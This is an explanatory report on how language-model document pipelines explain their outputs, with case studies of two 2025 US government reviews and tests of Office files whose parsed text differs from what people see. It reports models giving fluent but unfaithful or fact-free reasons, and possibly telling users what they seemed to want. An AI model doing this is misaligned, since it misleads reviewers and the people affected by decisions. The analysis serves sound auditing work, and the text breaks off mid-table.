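# Explaining the outputs of language model document pipelines: methods and reliability

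## How a document pipeline works and what can be explained at each stage

A document pipeline is a chain of steps that turns files such as invoices, contracts and grant applications into records with named fields, ready for a database or an accounting system. Until recently, people did most of this work by reading the page and typing in the values. Large language models now do much of it, and they often add a stated reason or a quotation from the source. An accounts clerk, an auditor or a supplier with an unpaid bill may have to rely on that reason or quotation. How useful it is depends on which step it refers to and how the system produced it.

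As an example, a buyer wants three fields from a one-page supplier invoice: supplier, date and total_due. The invoice lists a net amount of 1,000.00, value added tax (VAT) of 190.00 at 19%, and a total due of 1,190.00 at the foot of the page. Near the top, a box about the customer's account shows an old balance of 1,910.00. This balance is easy to mistake for the total due because it has the same digits in another order and also looks like money owed.

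| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What an explanation must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | A PDF or page image | Text, tables and positions | Which words did the software read? |
| Splitting and retrieval | The parsed text | The passages for the model | Which passages did the model receive? |
| Extraction | Passages, instructions, a list of fields | A record with supplier, date and total_due | Why this number? |
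| Validation | The record and a set of rules | A pass, or the failed rules | Which rule failed? |
| Decision | The checked record, the order, the payment policy | Pay, query or reject, with a written reason | Why this decision? |

### From the page to the decision

Parsing turns a file or page image into text, tables and positions that a model can read. In *MADP*, Gosmar and Zenezini (2026) describe an invoice system used in production. Its parser finds the text regions and tables, works out a reading order and writes the result as Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and tables. They tested the system on a sample of 100 documents, adding one component at a time. Document-level accuracy rose from 72.5% to 90% when they added the parser, the largest gain from any single component.

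A common parsing error is lost text. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, converted Spanish electricity bills to Markdown and found that their tool missed text in margins, images and graphical elements. If the sample invoice prints its total inside a coloured graphic, the parser may miss it and leave 1,910.00 as the only amount that looks payable. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) describes a pipeline at the German central bank in which older text extracts full of stray characters led to repetitions and unreliable model output. Office files can also reach a model in a form very different from what people see on screen. The useful explanation at this stage is therefore the parser's output, with the position of each word, shown next to an image of the page.

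Splitting cuts the parsed text into units, and retrieval picks out those that seem relevant to the task. A single page may need neither. But invoices often arrive as one long scan, and a splitter that misses a boundary puts a neighbour's total within the model's reach. Filters can do harm as well. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, built a pipeline for 4,322 submissions to a European Union consultation on consumer law, and it scores each paragraph from a PDF before the model gets it:

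score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × letters − 0.35 × digits

Each component lies between 0 and 1. Paragraphs that score 0.50 or more go to the model, and a paragraph scores zero if letters make up less than 0.35 of its characters. The letter threshold suits consultation prose, but on the sample invoice, the line "VAT 19% 190.00" has only three letters among fourteen characters (0.21). The filter would discard it unless the fallback that guarantees short documents a minimum number of passages restored it. For explanation, the valuable part of the design is the file it produces, which lists every paragraph with its score and whether the model received it. If a line is missing from the output, a reviewer can check whether it ever reached the model.

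In the extraction stage, the model fills in a schema, which is a list of fields, each with a name, a type and a description in ordinary language. The result is structured output, an answer in a fixed format with named fields. The format is usually JSON, a text format made of names and values. Gómez and Sánchez's prompt contains the task instructions, the bill in Markdown, and the schema. The descriptions matter because they can distinguish similar fields. Theirs separate the customer's name on the letter from the customer's name in the contract, which can differ within one bill. A buyer could likewise describe total_due as "the amount payable for this invoice, without earlier balances".

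Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a benchmark from the software vendor LlamaIndex, define the task as a function from a document and a schema to structured data and evidence. The evidence is the source page and a box around each value. If the document has no value for a field, the output must be null, the JSON marker for "no value". They list common failures, including picking the wrong occurrence of a fact and confusing similar dates, identifiers or amounts. An example of such confusion on the sample invoice is a total_due of 1910.00, which is wrong but still valid JSON. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in an unrelated benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, found that models of early 2026 produced valid output 90% of the time on one group of documents, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. They also distinguish omission, where the model leaves out a value that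 exists, from hallucination, where it supplies one that the source lacks.

A value can also change after the model has finished. In *Structured Data Extraction from Real Estate Documents*, Shehbaz and Moreno-García (2026) told their model to return null whenever a seller's questionnaire did not address a point. A later step replaced the missing values with "No". Nothing in the questionnaire supports these answers, and explaining the model's behaviour would not account for them, because the model did not produce them.

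Ordinary code does most of the validation. Peppol's *BR-CO-15*, a rule from a widely used standard for electronic invoices, requires the total with VAT to equal the total without VAT plus the VAT, and a breach is "fatal". A total with VAT of 1,190.00 passes, but 1,910.00 is too high by 720.00. The rule's name and the three amounts fully explain the failure. The buyer asked for only three fields, but the check also needs the net amount and the VAT, so the pipeline has to extract more than the buyer wants to keep.

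Gosmar and Zenezini's system runs the same sum along with other tests, such as whether the invoice date precedes the due date. When the tests pass, it raises the confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely a value is to be correct, to near certainty. Documents that fail, or whose scores fall below a set threshold, go to a person. The typical error here is to pass values that are consistent but wrong. If the model copied all three amounts from a neighbouring invoice in the batch, they would still add up. Format checks are weaker still. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026), which discusses accounts payable among other uses, treats a valid format as enough to admit a candidate value to the process, but not to establish that it is true.

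The last stage decides whether to pay, query or reject. *Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann et al., 2026) presents a nine-stage invoice pipeline from Google Cloud that ends in such a decision. Once the pipeline has grounds for rejection, it skips the remaining checks, so a record with no later failures doesn't mean the invoice would have passed those checks.

Either code or a language model can make a pipeline's final decision. At the German central bank, language models extract, normalise and interpret information, and a Python program then determines the result. A prompt in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) instead instructs a model to choose among outcomes such as approval, rejection and a request for missing documents, and to give a rationale that cites the documents. The path through the rules explains a decision made by code, whereas a model's stated reason is itself generated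 text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) draws this contrast for a system that applies legislation and returns each result with the named rules and quoted clauses behind it. Even in that system, a model drafts the rules and their citations, and if it omits a citation, the software looks for a passage with similar meaning. That passage may support the rule without being the text the model used to draft it.

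A typical error at this stage is giving a reason that was not the basis for the decision. For example, the model might query the invoice because the supplier's name is unfamiliar and then write that the amount differs from the order. Common scoring methods catch only some of these errors. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how AI-built agents compare supplier invoices with the agreed terms, uses a second language model to grade whether the stated reason names the correct discrepancy in enough detail for a reviewer to act on. This is a sensible criterion, but a reason that the agent composed after deciding on other grounds could still get full marks.

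Many systems in 2026 merge some of the five stages. Zhang and colleagues compare three designs. In the first, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, receives the pages and the schema and returns the record in a single call. In the second, a coding agent opens the file with tools, writes its own parsing code and revises its answer. In the third, a specialised service parses the document and extracts the data. It sometimes returns page positions, which the other two designs do not provide by default. The single call is cheap and simple, but it leaves no parsed text to inspect. If the model wrongly returns 1910.00, a reviewer cannot readily tell whether it misread the digits or read them correctly and chose the wrong amount.

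### Three meanings of "explanation"

People use the word "explanation" for a log of what the software did, for evidence that an output is correct, and for an account of why the model produced it. On the sample invoice, the log records that the parser ran, that the model received the whole page, that it returned 1190.00 and that the sum check passed. The evidence is the printed line "Total due 1,190.00" and the fact that 1,000.00 and 190.00 add up to 1,190.00. Neither the log nor the evidence shows why the model wrote that number. It may have copied the line, added the two amounts, or taken the last figure on the page.

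*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of record-keeping for AI agents, makes much the same distinction between what happened, what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it. In its examples, a tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. Evidence can also support an output without having influenced it. For example, a sentence in a contract may prove an extracted value right even though the model took the value from a summary elsewhere in the file.

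The research literature has terms for the last two meanings. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source corroborative when it supports the output and contributive when it influenced the model to produce it. They had training data in mind for contributive sources, but *ContextCite* (2024) applies the distinction to text that a user gives the model, which is the case that matters for a pipeline. Worledge and colleagues stress that checking a claim against outside sources does little to show why the model made it, and so offers little help in correcting the model when the claim is wrong.

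A buyer who just wants to pay the right amount often needs only the evidence for that amount. An explanation of why the model gave its answer matters more when the same model will read ten thousand more invoices, or when someone is accountable for a rejection.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which set out this distinction for language software, notes that an explanation can have either property without the other. One of its examples is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. The generator's explanations will sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model reached its decisions.

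Suppose the model returns 1190.00 for the sample invoice, with the explanation that it took the amount beside the words "Total due", but it actually picks the last amount on a page, whatever the label. If the words "Total due" are erased, it still returns 1190.00. If the account box is moved to the foot of the page, it returns the account balance, 1910.00. The original value is correct and the cited line exists, but the explanation is unfaithful. The problem would go unnoticed until a supplier printed the account balance at the bottom of an invoice.

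Now suppose that the model returns 1910.00, with the explanation that it took the figure in the account box because it read "balance" as the sum owed. The answer changes to 1190.00 if the box is deleted, or if the box is kept but the figure is relabeled as a customer number. The value is wrong, but the explanation fits the model's behavior. It is also the more useful of the two explanations, since it suggests fixing the error with a field description that excludes earlier balances.

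Faithfulness concerns the process, so neither a correct result nor a plausible explanation is evidence of it. Language models produce plausible explanations almost automatically. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this to training on enormous amounts of human writing, which teaches models to produce human-like answers and so to give reasons that sound like a person's. An explanation that convinces but misleads can be worse than none. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. The stakes are lower in an accounts office, but a fluent reason can likewise persuade a clerk not to check the page.

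### The families of method

Logs record what the software did, including inputs, outputs, times and versions. The Google Cloud pipeline writes a numbered JSON file at every stage, from 01_classification.json to 09_audit_log.json. A reviewer can use files like these to find the stage at which an amount changed, for example from 1,190.00 to 1,910.00. The model's calculation appears only as a single entry, which doesn't show how the model produced its output.

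Quotes and page positions give a value's provenance, the part of the source it is said to come from. The model may supply the quote itself, as in the pipeline of Bertaglia and colleagues, where the output format requires at least one quote for every topic. Alternatively, software can search the page for matching text afterwards. An output is grounded when its supporting text is present in the document. The wrong answer 1910.00 is grounded by this definition because it appears on the page, so a quote needs its label and surrounding text before it can count as evidence for total_due.

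Feature attribution assigns each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, writes the result as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), one for each token, the word or fragment of a word that a model handles as a unit. The simplest recipe deletes one part and measures the change in probability:

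aᵢ = p(1190.00 | whole page) − p(1190.00 | page without part i)

Scoring each part of the input by deleting it and measuring how the output changes has a known weakness. If an invoice prints its total twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, so both score near zero. Shapley methods, named after a result in game theory, avoid this problem by averaging a part's contribution over many combinations of the other parts. LIME fits a simple model to the large model's behaviour around a single input. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the numbers that represent each token, which requires access to the model itself. Some methods score pairs instead of single tokens, which suits invoices, where "Total due" and "1,190.00" mean little apart. Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that software computes them after the output, usually by changing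 the input and querying the model again.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the output, such as "without the account box, the model would have returned 1190.00". Another example is "had the order been for 1,190.00, the system would have paid", which a supplier can act on. Attribution assigns scores across the whole page, whereas a counterfactual identifies one edit, and several different edits may each correctly explain the same output.

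A self-explanation is an account of an output by the model that produced it. Sun classifies systems by the order in which they write the answer and the explanation. In predict-then-explain, the model produces an answer y from the input x (y ~ p(y | x)), then an explanation z from both (z ~ p(z | x, y)). In explain-then-predict, the model produces the explanation first (z ~ p(z | x)), then the answer (y ~ p(y | x, z)). Other systems learn to produce the two together. In structured output, the order of the fields can determine whether the model answers or explains first. If "reason" follows "total_due" in the JSON, the model has already written the number when it starts the reason, so the reason cannot have influenced the number. If "reason" comes first, it may have influenced the number, but this is not guaranteed.

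Reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, are the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. For example, a model might write that net 1,000.00 plus VAT 190.00 makes 1,190.00, and that the 1,910.00 belongs to an earlier period. Researchers introduced these traces to make models better at hard problems, and only later used them as explanations. The answer may depend on the steps, or the model may have written steps to fit an answer it would have given anyway.

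The last family of methods examines the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes and generates text. Researchers look for patterns that represent a concept, such as "earlier balance", or for circuits, which are groups of components that carry out part of a calculation. They can compare these with the reason the model gave. This approach comes closest to examining the process itself, but Sun cautions that a match between the stated reason and selected internal signals may cover only part of the computation. Companies that rent a model over the internet also usually cannot access its internal activity.

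### Why generated text is harder to explain than a label

Many attribution methods date from work on classifiers, programs that give one label to one input. A classifier that sorts incoming mail into "invoice" and "other" has a single output, and the question of which words raised the probability of "invoice" has a clear meaning. A language model produces its answer token by token. The probability of an answer y with T tokens, given the input x, is a product:

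p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes each factor as a classification over the model's whole vocabulary, with an input that grows at every step. On the sample invoice, the correct total and the old balance start with the same digit. If the model writes one digit at a time, the second digit determines which of the two amounts it writes. By the final zeros, little uncertainty remains, and an attribution for those zeros would point mainly to the digits the model had just written.

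Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, illustrates the problem with a model that translates "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". The French words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", so a method that scores everything in view may give them much of the total score. Someone who wants to know which word of the original accounts for "noir" needs the answer "black". Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Nguyen calls mistaking one for the other the self-attribution fallacy. An analyst who commits it sees most of the score on the model's own words and concludes that the source document played no part. Nguyen recommends stating five things with every set of scores: the quantity being explained, what the method holds fixed, the target output, the generation process, and the parts of the input that may receive a score. For the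 invoice, the quantity could be the log-probability of the complete value 1190.00, with its digits held fixed and only the text of the page eligible for a score.

A second difficulty is that the same answer can be written in many ways. "1190.00", "1,190.00" and "EUR 1190" are the same sum, and the probability of the answer is spread across all of them. A strict schema removes much of this variety. A decision field that allows only pay, query or reject is close to a classification again, at least when the model writes no reasoning before it. The wording of the written reason can still vary. If the VAT line is deleted from the page, the model may replace "The total matches the purchase order" with "The amount agrees with the order". The original sentence has become less probable, but the decision and the reason for it haven't changed. A method that scores the sentence word for word would then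 assign influence to the VAT line, even though the line affected only the phrasing.

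## Two US government reviews in which a model wrote the reasons

In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting body, used language models to help choose which contracts one federal agency should cancel and which grants another should end. In both reviews, the model returned a verdict with a short written reason. Journalists obtained the prompts and output from one review, and a lawsuit revealed those from the other, so outsiders can now compare the reasons with the underlying documents.

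### The Veterans Affairs contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the US armed forces. In February 2025, an executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA had about 76,000. Officials gave the job to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government. He started on 17 March and finished the first version of a tool to flag contracts on his second day. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the flagged contracts, and reported on them in June 2025. The tool had marked more than 2,000 contracts as "MUNCHABLE", Lavingia's word for contracts the VA could cancel.

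The script handled each contract in two passes, both using only the first 10,000 characters of the document (the first few pages). In the first pass, an OpenAI model extracted the contract number, the total value and other key details. In the second, it judged whether the contract was munchable and gave a reason. The same standing instructions preceded both passes, so the model received material about "soft services" and diversity programmes even when its only task was to copy out facts. Specialists in AI and government procurement told ProPublica, for a separate article on the prompts, that irrelevant instructions can make the output worse.

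The opening pages of a contract contain little more than summary information. From these pages, the model had to judge whether the price was reasonable, whether VA staff could do the work themselves, and whether the contract involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). It flagged very few contracts for DEI, and procurement experts thought information about DEI was unlikely to appear so early in a contract. Lavingia said he had to use an older model for which the VA already had an agreement. The experts noted that OpenAI models could accept more than 50 times as much text.

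A reader of the model's reasons would probably not have noticed that the model had seen only part of a contract. For one internet service contract, the model wrote that the work "could likely be performed in-house", which sounds like a judgement on the whole contract. Logging the length of the file and the length of the text sent to the model would have corrected that impression. Lavingia could have measured the effect by processing a sample of contracts in full, section by section, and counting the verdicts that changed.

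In the first pass, the model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. These values added up to about $37 billion. ProPublica traced errors in the values to outdated versions of contracts and to irrelevant numbers on the page. Asking for a supporting quotation would not necessarily have helped, because a wrong amount can be printed in the document, like the old balance of 1,910.00 on the sample invoice. But someone without expertise could have spotted the repetition by counting how often each value occurred, and the correct amounts were available in USASpending, a public database. Lavingia acknowledged the errors and told ProPublica that VA staff later corrected them.

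For another contract, the first pass returned "not found" for every field. The second pass still ran, and the model labelled the contract munchable. The stated reason began "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", followed by an assumption that the contract was for administrative or related support services and a conclusion that it met the criteria. The contract actually paid for preventive maintenance of ceiling lifts at VA medical centres. Hospital staff use these lifts to reposition patients, and the contract describes them as critical safety devices for employees and patients.

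The reason is fluent and refers to Lavingia's criterion, but it contains no fact about the contract and would fit any contract whose text had failed to reach the model. A careful reviewer could have learned from it that the system counted missing evidence of patient care as grounds for cancellation, but not why the evidence was missing. The passage about the lifts may have come after the first 10,000 characters, the parser may have produced no readable text, or the model may have overlooked text it received. These failures need different fixes, and distinguishing them would require a copy of the exact text sent to the model.

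Lavingia could have found the problem before reviewing any real contracts by running the second pass on a blank page. An answer of "munchable" would have shown that missing text counted against every contract. A simple fix is a rule that stops any record without a description and sends it to a person.

The prompt also failed to define "core medical/benefits", DEI or a "necessary consultant", and it gave no method for deciding whether a price was reasonable. Nearly every reason nonetheless included some form of the phrase "direct patient care", and about a third included the claim that VA staff could do the work. The model's output for one compliance contract described the services as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" but still recommended cancellation because they were not direct care.

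Anyone who read twenty of these reasons would have seen that the criterion, as worded, counted against almost everything that keeps a hospital running. The reasons don't show whether that wording really determined each verdict, which would take a test such as rewording the criterion and running the contracts again. The people revising the prompt seem to have looked only for contracts that the model had wrongly failed to flag. ProPublica found that all the clarifications based on past mistakes dealt with contracts of this kind. Lavingia thought that one set of these clarifications probably followed a complaint from a DOGE colleague that an earlier version was not aggressive enough.

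Lavingia's main defence was that his tool did not make the final decision. He said he gave the list to VA employees, with the munchable contracts at the top, and that the department cancelled none "without human review". He also said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, similarly said that contracting experts and senior staff review each contract several times before the department cancels or reduces it.

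### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and public programmes. In early April 2025, it ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), written by the judge who later ruled on the case, gives the fullest account of how this happened. NEH staff first rated grants from the Biden years as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection to DEI and related subjects. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then looked for more grants to end, including among those marked "N/A".

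Fox began with a keyword search, using a list of "Detection Codes" that included "tribal", "immigrants", "melting pot" and "gay". This method was crude, but anyone with the list and the grant descriptions could repeat the search and see which word had matched. For each description, he then asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. According to the exhibit list in the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, he submitted 1,162 descriptions and also told the model not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description".

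The prompt put the answer before the reason, so the reason could not have influenced the answer. The reason might still have described what led to the answer, but the procedure did not test this.

It also seems that no one checked the output against the instructions. The reason for a grant on the history of plastics in American cities runs to nearly 180 characters, opens with the forbidden words "This description" and ends with an unrequested "#DEI". Either the model failed to follow the prompt or Fox used different versions of it. The extra characters were harmless in themselves, but counting them automatically would have exposed the irregular answers, and a log of the exact prompt used for each answer would have shown whether the prompt had changed.

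The answers also changed meaning before they reached the officials who used them. Fox had asked whether a grant related "at all" to DEI, without defining the term, and he later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. A mention of culture or identity could therefore be enough for a "Yes". The resulting spreadsheets had columns headed "Yes / No DEI?" and "DEI Rationale". An official reading them would see each grant classified as DEI or not, although the model had only answered whether the grant had some connection to DEI.

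Some of the reasons in the court record are so thin that a few more queries would have put them to the test.

| Grant | Reason from ChatGPT | A test of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pavilion for a whale skeleton at a whaling museum | An "inclusive and impactful experience" | Delete "inclusive" from the description and ask again |
| Edition of laws inscribed in classical Rome | "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" | Supply a definition of DEI and ask which part of it the grant meets |
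| Digitising radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra | Sharing "valuable cultural heritage" | Ask the same question about archives that DOGE spared, such as George Washington's papers |
| Study of how the plastics industry influenced city rules | The industry's influence on municipal officials | Submit the description ten times and count the answers |

If removing the word "inclusive" from the whaling museum's summary changed the answer to "No", the classification depended on that one adjective. If the answer stayed "Yes", the model could give that answer without the feature it had cited. The spared archives would serve as a control group. If they also received "Yes" with a reason about heritage, the question could not distinguish the grants DOGE wanted to end from those it wanted to keep.

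Another possible explanation for the weak reasons, suggested by McMahon, is that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted grounds for ending grants, and supplied them. This is conjecture, but it can be tested. Earlier requests could have influenced later answers if Fox submitted all the descriptions in one conversation, but if each went into a new conversation, only the wording of the prompt could have had this effect. A log of the sessions would show whether the descriptions shared a conversation, and a comparison with a neutrally worded question would show how much the wording mattered.

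Even a faithful reason could only have explained the model's answer about a summary of the grant. Neither DOGE employee read the applications, the project websites or the expert reviews. Cavanaugh testified that they relied on the description, the grant amount and whether any money was still outstanding. The spreadsheet left out the same kind of information as the VA tool, but because Fox started from text that someone had already condensed, whereas Lavingia's script cut off long documents.

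Fox merged the model's answers with the ratings from NEH staff, and the combined lists went to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. With a column recording the author of each entry, he could have distinguished the judgements of colleagues who knew the programmes from those of a chatbot that had read a short description.

The grantees saw none of this. One version of the termination notice said that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the NEH was redirecting its funds in support of the president's agenda. The standard letter gave no reasons specific to the individual grant, so a historian whose project had received a "Yes" because of one word in its summary had no way to point out the mistake.

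### The judgment of 7 May 2026

Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued. McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the material facts. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment by discriminating on the basis of viewpoint and perceived association with the Biden administration. She also held that they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to end NEH grants.

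Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", and the government's lawyers suggested that ChatGPT, rather than the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument. She reasoned that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. She also noted that neither Fox nor the government could name one case in which Fox had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

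That gap matters beyond this lawsuit, because calling the model an "intermediary step" is a claim about how the pipeline works. If a person really makes the decision after seeing the model's answer, some final decisions should differ from the model's answers. A log of the model's answer, the reviewer's decision and the reviewer's own reason would show how often they differed.

McMahon did not rule on faithfulness, meaning whether the rationales reflected the process that produced ChatGPT's answers, and no one presented an experiment on the question. The government had argued that the court would have to examine each grant to see whether DOGE had classified it properly. McMahon replied that the label's accuracy made no difference, because a grant with the label was marked for termination either way. By her count, DOGE ended 1,057 grants on this basis alone.

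The opinion's equal protection section, however, treats the model's explanations as its actual reasons. McMahon writes that hundreds of rationales make clear that ChatGPT answered "Yes" solely because a grant involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait. One example concerns a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in Louisiana after the Civil War. ChatGPT's rationale was that the film explored an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights". This is an untested account of how the model reached its answer. To test it, a researcher would change the race of the victims in the description and see whether the answer changed.

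Her conclusion has firmer support because it concerns what the officials did. When asked why the documentary counted as DEI, Fox testified, "It's focused on a singular race." His keyword list also contained racial and ethnic terms. Once an organisation's staff have adopted a generated reason as their own, it can be good evidence of why the organisation acted, even if it is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

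The court could examine the process only because records of it survived and the plaintiffs obtained them. The government first produced 27 documents, which it presented as the complete record. They did not explain how the grants were selected or mention ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, including material on the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. She wrote that the court could not have determined from the original 27 documents alone whether the agency's stated justifications reflected its actual decision-making.

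McMahon declared the terminations unlawful, permanently barred the government from enforcing them and ordered it to rescind the notices. Her order does not require immediate payment of the grants. The plaintiffs' own appeal concerned separate claims about the closure of NEH offices and programmes. ACLS, one of the associations that sued, reported in *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) that oral argument in that appeal was scheduled for 29 May 2026.

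### Whether human review catches the errors

In both reviews, people were involved after the model gave its answer and before the final decision. How much protection this gave depends on what they could see, how much time they had and whether anyone had to act on what they said.

The NEH case provides the better evidence, because witnesses testified under oath. McDonald read rationales critically. On 1 April 2025, he wrote to Fox that DOGE should let a project continue wherever the rationale made clear that the project had no DEI component. When lawyers later showed him the rationale for a project to digitise flap books, historical volumes with movable parts, he said that it "mischaracterizes the grant". A bad explanation can thus help a reviewer, who can see flaws in it that a bare "Yes" would not reveal. But the review corrected none of the errors McDonald had raised. He had acknowledged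 in his April email that the decision was DOGE's, and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation.

The public evidence on the VA is less conclusive. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of the more than 2,000 contracts on Lavingia's list, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop better cancer treatments. This does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations, and reviewers may have saved many other contracts. But many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round, before Lavingia's analysis, some staff had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited their justification to 255 characters, which is hardly enough to explain what a ceiling lift does and why a hospital needs it.

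Experiments suggest that written explanations can also weaken review. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched people think aloud as they used a language model to answer factual questions. They then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 participants. Explanations made participants more likely to rely on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

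The participants were not officials reviewing contracts, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but its direction is worrying for both reviews. The NEH spreadsheet gave readers an explanation without a quotation or a link to the application, which is close to the condition in which participants relied more on wrong answers. A limit of 120 characters also leaves little room for the inconsistencies that made participants more cautious.

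In an earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether factual claims were true. Some read explanations from ChatGPT, while others read passages retrieved by a search system. Those with the explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to follow the model when its explanation was wrong. Showing people two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, reduced this overreliance but brought no significant improvement over the retrieved passages.

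An agency could apply this design to its own lists. For the whaling museum, ChatGPT could have written the best case for and against a link to DEI, so the reviewer would have read the case for a link alongside a plain statement that the exhibit was about whaling. Giving the reviewer the full application would probably have helped more, because it contained facts that the model never had.

An organisation that relies on human review can also measure how well that review works. It could add contracts with known errors, such as a wrong value or a reason based on an empty record, to the list and count how many the reviewers catch. It could also have a second group judge the same contracts without the model's reasons and compare the two groups' decisions. Reviewers should also look at a sample of contracts that the model did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones cannot reveal the ones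 it missed.

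## Office files that reach the model differently from what people see

A reviewer who opens the original file can catch a wrong value only if the screen shows what the model received. With Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, the two can differ. Each file is a ZIP archive of linked parts in a markup format called Office Open XML. Office programs combine these parts into the page, sheet or slide that people see, but a language model usually gets text from a different program that reads the parts directly. Most applications use such programs because they cost roughly a hundredth as much as turning each page into an image for a vision-language model. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) measures how much the extracted text differs from what people see. Li calls the programs extractors, although they parse the file before a model picks out any fields.

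### Three decisions about what the model reads

The parser has to choose which parts of a file to pass to the model. A Word file can contain headers, footers, footnotes and hidden text besides its body, and a presentation can contain speaker notes. A parser that reads only the body leaves out footers that people can see. In one of Li's test files, a pump manual gives the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in its footer, so a summary based on the body alone can be accurate but omit the limit. A parser that reads everything also passes on text that people don't see on screen.

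A parser's output also depends on whether it applies display rules. Excel stores a cell's value separately from the format that controls its appearance. Li's budget spreadsheet stores 1,000,000 under a common format that shows figures in thousands, so people see $1,000, but most parsers output 1,000,000. The right number depends on the rest of the sheet. If a heading reads "in thousands", the stored number is the real amount, and a model given both the heading and that number may multiply by a thousand again. Formulas cause a similar problem because the file keeps the last calculated result beside the formula. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Excel recalculates a cell and displays 57,299, while a parser that cannot calculate passes on a planted result of 92,874.

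Finally, the parser turns a two-dimensional layout into a single sequence of text, a step Li calls serialization. PowerPoint files record the position of each text box but not the reading order. Some parsers follow the order in which the file lists the boxes, and others sort them by coordinates. A slide that reads "Contractor indemnifies Client" can therefore reach the model as "Client indemnifies Contractor", which reverses the obligation.

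### What the ingestion tests found

Li examined ten widely used open-source parsers. Li first analysed source code to find places from which the software could read text, then put a unique marker in each place in test documents and searched the output for it. In 31 kinds of place, the output of at least one parser differed from the default Office view. Parsers exposed text that people could not see in 19 of these and lost visible text in the other 12. Word parsers mainly lost text, while PowerPoint parsers mainly added it. Six of the seven spreadsheet parsers output the stored value instead of the displayed one, and four of the five PowerPoint parsers scrambled a simple slide with two rows of two boxes.

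The features that cause these differences are common. In a sample of 2,229 real files, 7% of spreadsheets had a number format that materially changed a displayed value, 56% of Word documents had a footer, and 71% of presentations had speaker notes. The differences can be useful. For example, someone who wants a summary of a talk may want it to cover the speaker notes, as long as the summary makes clear where that material came from.

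To see whether the differences changed answers, Li built test documents for five scenarios, none of which contained hidden instructions to the model. In October 2026, Li ran each scenario ten times on each of four chat assistants and four coding agents, which choose their own tools to open a file. Li counted a system as misled if it adopted the reading that people would not see and mentioned no discrepancy. This happened in 64% of the 400 trials.

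| Company | Chat assistant | Misled | Coding agent | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | 100% | Antigravity | 22% |
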